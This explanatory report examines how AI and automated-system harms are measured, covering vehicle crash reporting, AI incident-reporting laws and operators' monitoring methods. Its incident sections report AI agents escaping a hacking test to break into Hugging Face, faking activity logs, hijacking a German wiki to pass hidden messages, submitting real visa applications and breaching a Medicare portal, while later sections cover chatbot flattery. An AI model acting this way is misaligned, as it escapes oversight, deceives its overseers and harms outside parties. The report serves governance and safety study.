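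A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The form has fields for the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit, injuries, airbags and a narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. An outsider trying to establish whether the software caused a crash would want all three. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told the agency that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA sees the full text, so the redactions mainly limit what researchers, journalists and state governments can find out.

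The deadlines run from the day a company receives "notice" of a crash, and companies differ greatly in how much they learn about crashes. A robotaxi operator has sensors and a live connection to every car, while a carmaker whose customers use Level 2 assistance may not learn of a crash unless somebody reports it. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports argued that a company with the technical means to detect crashes should have a duty to look for them. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which covers information from any source but does not require companies to look for crashes. On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

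The 2025 amendment also makes it harder to compare the number of reports over time. It introduced the $1,000 threshold, removed most duplicate reports and ended the requirement to file monthly when there was nothing to report. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, kept the amended order unchanged and estimated that it would bring in reports on about 3,700 Level 2 crashes and 5,400 automated driving crashes a year. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

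Some dangerous behaviour doesn't cause a crash, so it isn't reported. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and self-driving cars from several companies have got in the way of emergency crews. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because it would mean extra work for companies, and relies on complaints and the press to learn about them.

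### From crashes to a crash rate

Crash rates are usually calculated per million miles driven, but the order does not require companies to disclose their mileage. Commenters asked for this requirement in 2026, and NHTSA refused, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can demand mileage once it opens an investigation. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only company with a public crash rate.

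Waymo's peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel. It uses police crash records and traffic volumes from the cities where Waymo operates to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. The estimate includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars used, and it gives more weight to the places where Waymo drove most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

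Waymo repeats the calculation on its website as the miles accumulate. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. The published percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate.

Waymo gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved the figures. The injury rate is based on about 182 crashes, so its interval is fairly narrow, roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The figure for serious crashes is much less certain because there were only three. By the same method, the long-run average for that distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 9, which is still far below 58.

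The intervals leave out errors in the benchmark, which are probably the larger worry. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city and that it cannot easily put an interval on the estimate. The benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate is similar in both cities, so most of the difference between its 71 per cent reduction in Phoenix and its 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco comes from the benchmark.

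Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data would not count such a car as involved. This keeps the two sides consistent, but the comparison then omits a crash in which a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other. The benchmark describes average driving, which includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a lower crash rate does not establish that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

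An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result for injuries in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and events that were not crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, the driverless Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

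The researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report is open to dispute. But human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance, so the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded about 136 of Waymo's to reverse the finding. The results for single cities are less certain. The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Both analyses also depend on Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports.

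IIHS is more critical of the federal data than of the cars. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand greatly. A planned NHTSA rule on automated driving might help. According to the federal regulatory agenda, published by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the agency would identify metrics for the rule "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

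### Why most medical AI has no such rate

A crash is hard to miss because it leaves damage, sensor data and often a police report. When an AI tool fails to detect a tumour, nothing visible happens that day. The cancer may be discovered two years later at another hospital, where nobody knows that AI was used to analyse the first scan.

Exposure is also easier to measure for cars, because they record their mileage. Hospitals and manufacturers may know how many scans a tool has read, but they do not have to include that number in a MAUDE report.

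Even a known miss rate would not show whether a tool was harming patients. If radiologists working alone would have missed 15 per cent of the same cancers, a tool that missed 12 per cent would be an improvement. Road safety researchers can estimate how human drivers perform from decades of police records and traffic counts. Few hospitals have similar records of their doctors' errors, so the comparison usually has to come from a trial or a specially designed study.

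Not all vehicles meet these conditions, and some medical AI nearly does. Carmakers must report serious Level 2 crashes they learn of, but they do not have to disclose how many miles customers drove with the system on. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in which a language model had given advice. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final patient records. This rate has a known denominator, but it measures dangerous advice rather than harm to patients. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

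## Required reports under AI laws

The reporting rules for medical devices and cars cover AI only when it is part of a device or a car, so they do not cover hiring tools, chatbots or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). According to Wei and Heim, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California passed a reporting law that September, and New York and Illinois have followed. These laws require a report only if an event is serious enough, and several of the best-known AI failures of 2026 either fell below the threshold or arguably did.

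### Who has to report what

| | EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models, defined by training cost and computing power |
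| Threshold | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident"; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incident" | Essentially the same as California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
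| Recipient | National authority | EU AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new state office, DIGIT |
| What the public sees | No routine publication | No routine publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the office |
| Status | Effectively postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

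Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Providers may send an incomplete report at first. According to the law firm Freshfields, they must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

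The model in the invented benefits office would probably count as high-risk in an EU country, but the single mother's case might never be reported. A seven-week wait and two months' unpaid rent are unlikely to qualify as serious harm to health or property. Sex discrimination would breach fundamental rights law, but nobody can detect it from one claimant's file. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance also sets a high threshold for harms to fundamental rights, to prevent excessive reporting.

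The draft is more helpful on faults that appear only across many cases. Its examples of a malfunction include a significant drop in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A provider that noticed such a drop would have to report it if it led to one of the listed harms.

In practice, these duties have not started. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in welfare or hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Articles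 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, but this probably matters little, because both apply only to high-risk systems and Chapter III contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For the article's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay", the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office could now enforce the rules for these models. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide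 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
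- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anybody is hurt, and it excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it.

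California's reporting form has to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. It doesn't have to include how much the model was used, so the state could not calculate a harm rate from the reports alone. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Members of the public can also submit reports through the Office of Emergency Services' online portal, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the office has to review only reports from developers.

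An earlier version of New York's bill went further. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (San Francisco Public Press, *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*), which could have included some near misses. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, now use essentially California's definition.

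### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, most likely because it had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. European Commission guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

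Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the Act itself required a report, and part of the dispute is about the incident's consequences. Nobody died, and there was no known disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so Fischer and Presta consider the incident arguably outside the definition. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis from July, left the question open because the answer depended on facts still under investigation. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

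The other dispute is whether the Act covers internal tests. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably does not, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers whose models are already on the market. On this reading, the Act offers no clear reporting channel for accidents during the most demanding tests, which usually take place before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

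The exemption may not cover the whole incident. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, but HSF Kramer notes that the company named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable pre-release model". This wording suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. If so, Article 55 more plausibly applied to that model's part in the incident. The Code is a firmer basis for expecting a report because it explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches, but a developer that had not signed it could have relied on Küsters's reading and not reported the incident.

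The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that the investigation also covers Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Office can seek evidence without waiting for an incident report. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

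An unclear reporting threshold leaves much to the company's judgment, as OpenAI's later filings show. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts in two months. Nothing was stolen, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that unintended behaviour with no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. OpenAI sent no formal report about another case, the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

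At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law does not require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of California's four categories plainly do not apply, because the incident caused no known death or injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage. The deception category is harder to rule out, because outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. But a report would have been due only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. The officials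 gave their view more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings.

The law's supporters are also unsure how well it works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leadership opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation.

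### The visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, in May and again in August, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

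An episode like this would be hard to fit into California's or the EU's definition because it caused no serious harm. The federal government responded by asking for reports of a wider range of events. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. But Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required such reports.

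A day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The definition covers such events even if they affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused primarily by an attacker's instructions. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

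Hoefer thinks the visa applications come close to meeting the new definition of a control incident. The guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause, and it sets up channels for sharing reports with the three agencies. It covers more kinds of event than California's law and calls for more evidence about them, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

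Broad definitions and short deadlines don't help if the developer doesn't notice the event. For example, Philadelphia's police received a false tip in July from one of Anthropic's models, as the company later disclosed. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. California's 15-day deadline would have started only when Anthropic discovered the event, just as carmakers' deadlines start only when they have notice of a crash. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover of the German wiki.

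Companies can also be slow to report an event after they discover it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Article 73 addresses this problem by allowing incomplete first reports, but only for high-risk systems.

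### Wider reporting and the objections to it

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, proposes that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which a breach of another company's servers revealed serious weaknesses but did not clearly trigger a duty to report. California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these describe what a company thinks could go wrong rather than actual incidents.

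Reporting every near miss could overwhelm a regulator. Suppose six developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and an agent oversteps a limit in one of every 100,000. If each case required a full report, the regulator would receive about 22,000 a year, most of them trivial. It could instead require full reports for the most serious cases and quarterly totals for the rest, along with the number of tasks run. The totals would take little time to read, and the task counts would supply the exposure figure that California's reports lack.

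A narrower rule has a precedent in medical devices, where US manufacturers already report malfunctions that caused no harm but could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discuss voluntary channels as well as mandatory thresholds. Voluntary reports could reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are.

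GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Outside investigators currently need the company's permission. OpenAI let some investigate after the Hugging Face incident, but on the condition that they not examine how well OpenAI had responded. Küsters points to aviation, where independent accident investigation covers test flights as well as certified operations.

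Confidentiality is a reasonable objection to publishing everything that investigators find. A full account of how an agent escaped could help attackers, and California's legislature justified exempting reports from public records requests on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A regulator could still see the full account and share the lessons with other developers, as GovAI proposes. California's planned anonymised summaries are a weaker solution. The state will have nothing to summarise if no incident has met the threshold, and because few companies build frontier models, a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes.

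Developers may also fear that a candid report will be used against them. Hoefer notes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns companies that affected users may still bring civil claims.

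GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had made a similar proposal and added a financial incentive for a voluntary scheme, in which developers would pay a deposit and gradually recover it by taking part in good faith. If reporting an incident protected a company from all liability for it, injured people could lose their claims. A narrower safe harbour could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records.

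Wider rules would also have to cover models below the computing thresholds and models whose developers cannot see how people use them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's thresholds are a poor guide to the risks of agents, because those risks depend on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, the developer may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents.

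Small developers would find such duties the hardest to meet. Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft reporting template as extensive and the deadlines as short. The EU justified the Digital Omnibus partly on the grounds that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports on less powerful models. Its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

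The burden of reporting depends partly on how the government collects the reports. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government could start small and expand, without a new agency or much more spending. Matias and Zhang recommend public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, since New York's law gives some companies a reason not to report. A small deployer such as the benefits office might file a short form first, and a longer one only if the regulator decides to investigate.

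## Operators' own usage and performance records

The deadlines in reporting laws start when a company notices a problem, and what it notices depends largely on its own records. Those records also show how much people used the system, which news databases and most legally required reports don't. A lender knows how many applications its model scored, and a chatbot company knows how many conversations took place. Either could calculate how often a problem occurred per use, as long as it could recognise the problem.

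Software companies have long monitored their products this way. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 developers were converging on a set of automated quality checks, and that a later version, called "MLOps", was made for predictive models. They add that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

### Logs and drift

A useful log entry for a predictive model records the time, the model's version, the inputs as the model received them, the score, what the staff did next, and a case number that links the entry to the eventual result. If the hypothetical benefits office kept only the flags, it could see that flags had doubled since March, but not whether the applicants had changed or the software company had installed an update. Investigators of a single incident read log entries one at a time, while people monitoring the system analyze them in bulk.

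An operator can start by checking its logs for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how well its outputs fit reality. Changes in inputs are easier to detect because the operator already has all the data. A common measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides an input, such as applicants' declared income, into bands and compares each band's share of cases now with its share in a reference period. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results.

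| Income band | Share in training data | Share this month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so the office would do nothing. A significance test on the same data would flag the shift, because chance would almost never move the shares this far among the month's 1,700 or so applications. The index measures how big the shift is and the test checks whether it is real, but neither shows whether it hurts anyone.

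Input tests also miss the more dangerous kind of drift. Suppose the model learned that savings above €5,000 often accompany irregular claims, and then the law changes to let claimants keep €10,000. Applicants declare the same savings as before, so the input tests detect no change. The model still flags the same people, but many of them are now within the rules. To detect this, the office has to compare the flags with what its investigators found. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the field's unsolved problems.

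### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A lender that counts a loan as failed if the borrower defaults within a year has to wait until January 2027 for the full results on loans it made in January 2026. If its model went wrong that January, a lender making 1,000 loans a month will make about 12,000 more with the faulty model before it has one complete month of results. It can look at early missed payments in the meantime, but it has to compare loans of the same age. Newer loans have had less time to default, so the average default rate across all loans makes a fast-growing lender look safer than it is.

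Operators' records can't show outcomes that the system's decisions prevented. For example, a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. Suppose a model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 350 of them default. If 40 per cent of the 3,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender turned away 1,800 people who would have repaid. If only 10 per cent would have defaulted, it turned away 2,700. The lender's records would show the same 7,000 loans and 350 defaults in either case. If the model is unfairly harsh on one group, its refusals also prevent the repayments that would have shown this.

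The lender could fill the gap by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 150 such loans, it would expect about 60 defaults in the first case and 15 in the second, a difference easily large enough to tell the two cases apart. The benefits office could likewise investigate a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag. However, the lender would lose money on some of the loans, and the office would delay payments to people it has no reason to suspect. A hospital could hardly use this method, because it would have to ignore a random sample of its alarms to find out which patients would have become ill.

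Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a hospital's model warns of sepsis and the staff give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop it, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. For anyone looking for harm, the more worrying case is a decision that makes the prediction come true. A lender that charges higher interest to people with poor scores may push some of them into the default that the scores predicted, and its records would then make the model look accurate.

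### Estimating a rare behaviour from flagged conversations

Chatbot logs don't come with labels like "repaid" or "defaulted" in loan records, so an operator that wants to know how often users talk about suicide, for instance, needs a classifier to identify those conversations. Today the classifier is often another language model given a written definition of what to look for. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged.

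Suppose 0.15 per cent of a million conversations show the behaviour, and the classifier has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Does not show it | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.13 per cent of conversations, more than seven times the true share, and only 12 per cent of the flags are right. Most are wrong because the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 998,500 ordinary conversations, which is far more than the 90 per cent it correctly flags of the 1,500 that show the behaviour. The same classifier would look excellent on a test set in which half the conversations showed the behaviour, because 99 per cent of its flags would be right.

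An operator that knows both error rates can correct for them. The flagged share is made up of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00134 / 0.89, which is the true 0.15 per cent.

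The correction works only if the error rates are right, and for rare behaviours a tiny error in the specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the operator believes the specificity is 99 per cent when it is really 98.9 per cent. The classifier then flags 1.23 per cent of conversations, and the corrected figure is about 0.26 per cent, almost double the true prevalence. If the specificity is really 99.2 per cent, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the sensitivity is really 80 per cent rather than the assumed 90, the estimate only falls to 0.13 per cent.

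The operator would need about 38,000 hand-labelled ordinary conversations to measure a specificity of 99 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point. Having people check a random sample of the flags takes less work. If they read 1,000 of the 11,335 flags and judge 119 to be right, the number of real cases among all the flags is probably between 1,100 and 1,600. This method does not require knowing the specificity, but it leaves out the cases that the classifier missed.

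Finding the missed cases is harder, because in the example only one unflagged conversation in about 6,600 is a real case. Readers who check 3,000 of them will most likely find none. The rule of three, used earlier for the benefits office's 300 telephone calls, then gives an upper limit on the rate of missed cases. If a behaviour has a rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule sets the limit at 3/n because that chance falls to about 5 per cent there. For 3,000 conversations, the limit is one in 1,000, so the classifier could have missed up to 989 cases in the million, compared with the 1,350 it found.

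Even that limit assumes the readers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles. It also assumes the conversations are a random sample and independent of one another, so 3,000 conversations from 30 heavy users provide much less information than 3,000 from different people.

False alarms are also a problem for staff who read flags to help people rather than to estimate a rate. In this example, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 113,000 flags a day, and nearly 100,000 of them would be false alarms. At OpenAI, only a very small team reviews disturbing ChatGPT conversations, and it has more messages to search than it can handle, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

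### Summaries of conversations

A classifier only counts what somebody has already defined. To look for problems that nobody has thought of, an operator needs an overview of what people use the system for, and reading private conversations to get one would be intrusive as well as impossibly slow. Anthropic published an early solution in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that uses a language model to summarise conversations so that analysts see only general patterns. It works in five steps:

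1. A model extracts certain attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
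4. The software arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad themes such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by other attributes, such as the share of requests that the chatbot refused.

Clio also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any finished summaries that still contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The network could be detected only by looking at patterns across accounts.

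Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It assigned 94 per cent to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe common uses but weak evidence that it can detect rare harms, since a tool that misplaces 6 per cent of chats could easily miss or falsely report a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 1,000. The published analysis of Claude also excluded business customers, so it could not reveal harms that arise when, for example, a hospital or bank uses the model.

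The privacy protection can keep analysts from seeing rare harms. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, a harm that appeared in 30 out of 100,000 might never form its own group. Larger samples would help with rare harms that are spread across many accounts, but not with a harm confined to a handful of them.

The privacy protection is hard to verify. Because the summaries are free text, Tamkin and colleagues could not apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal about any one person. They relied on testing instead, and found no groups with private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations. But the rule of three applies here to the number of groups, not conversations. If each group contained at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 groups, and a leak in 3 per cent of them would still be compatible with finding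 none. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) treats this as a security problem and examines what private information someone could extract from such summaries by trying.

Anthropic has since used Clio to look for signs that its chatbot might be disempowering people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. The paper defines disempowerment as a conversation leading people to false beliefs about reality, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The researchers had a model rate each conversation's potential to cause each of these, and check for conditions that could make them worse, such as a vulnerable user.

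Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. The summaries describe users who asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and apparently sent them unchanged.

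At rates this low, the results depend heavily on the classifier's specificity. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would produce 1,500 false cases in a sample of this size, more than the total number of conversations with severe reality distortion potential. The descriptions of recurring patterns are more reliable than the rates, because occasional false positives would not create a detailed pattern across many accounts.

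Sharma and colleagues call most of what they measured potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They did find some evidence of actual harm. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Others had acted on conspiracy theories the chatbot had endorsed. These cases give only a minimum for actual harm, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single conversations, so it could not track dependence that grew over months.

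The study also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The data came from conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, and Sharma and colleagues warn that a change in who gives feedback could explain the trend. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to either.

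To find unknown problems, OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong (Sheahan 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). The search covered only users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, without a backup. The fault was very hard to spot in the code because the request was ambiguous, but the user replied that all the data had gone.

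Looking for unhappy users works well for finding harms that users dislike, but Anthropic's findings suggest that it would miss some others. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A user who is pleased to hear that a persecution theory is correct shows no drop in mood. An operator that relies on this method will therefore overlook flattery, and may even count it as a success.

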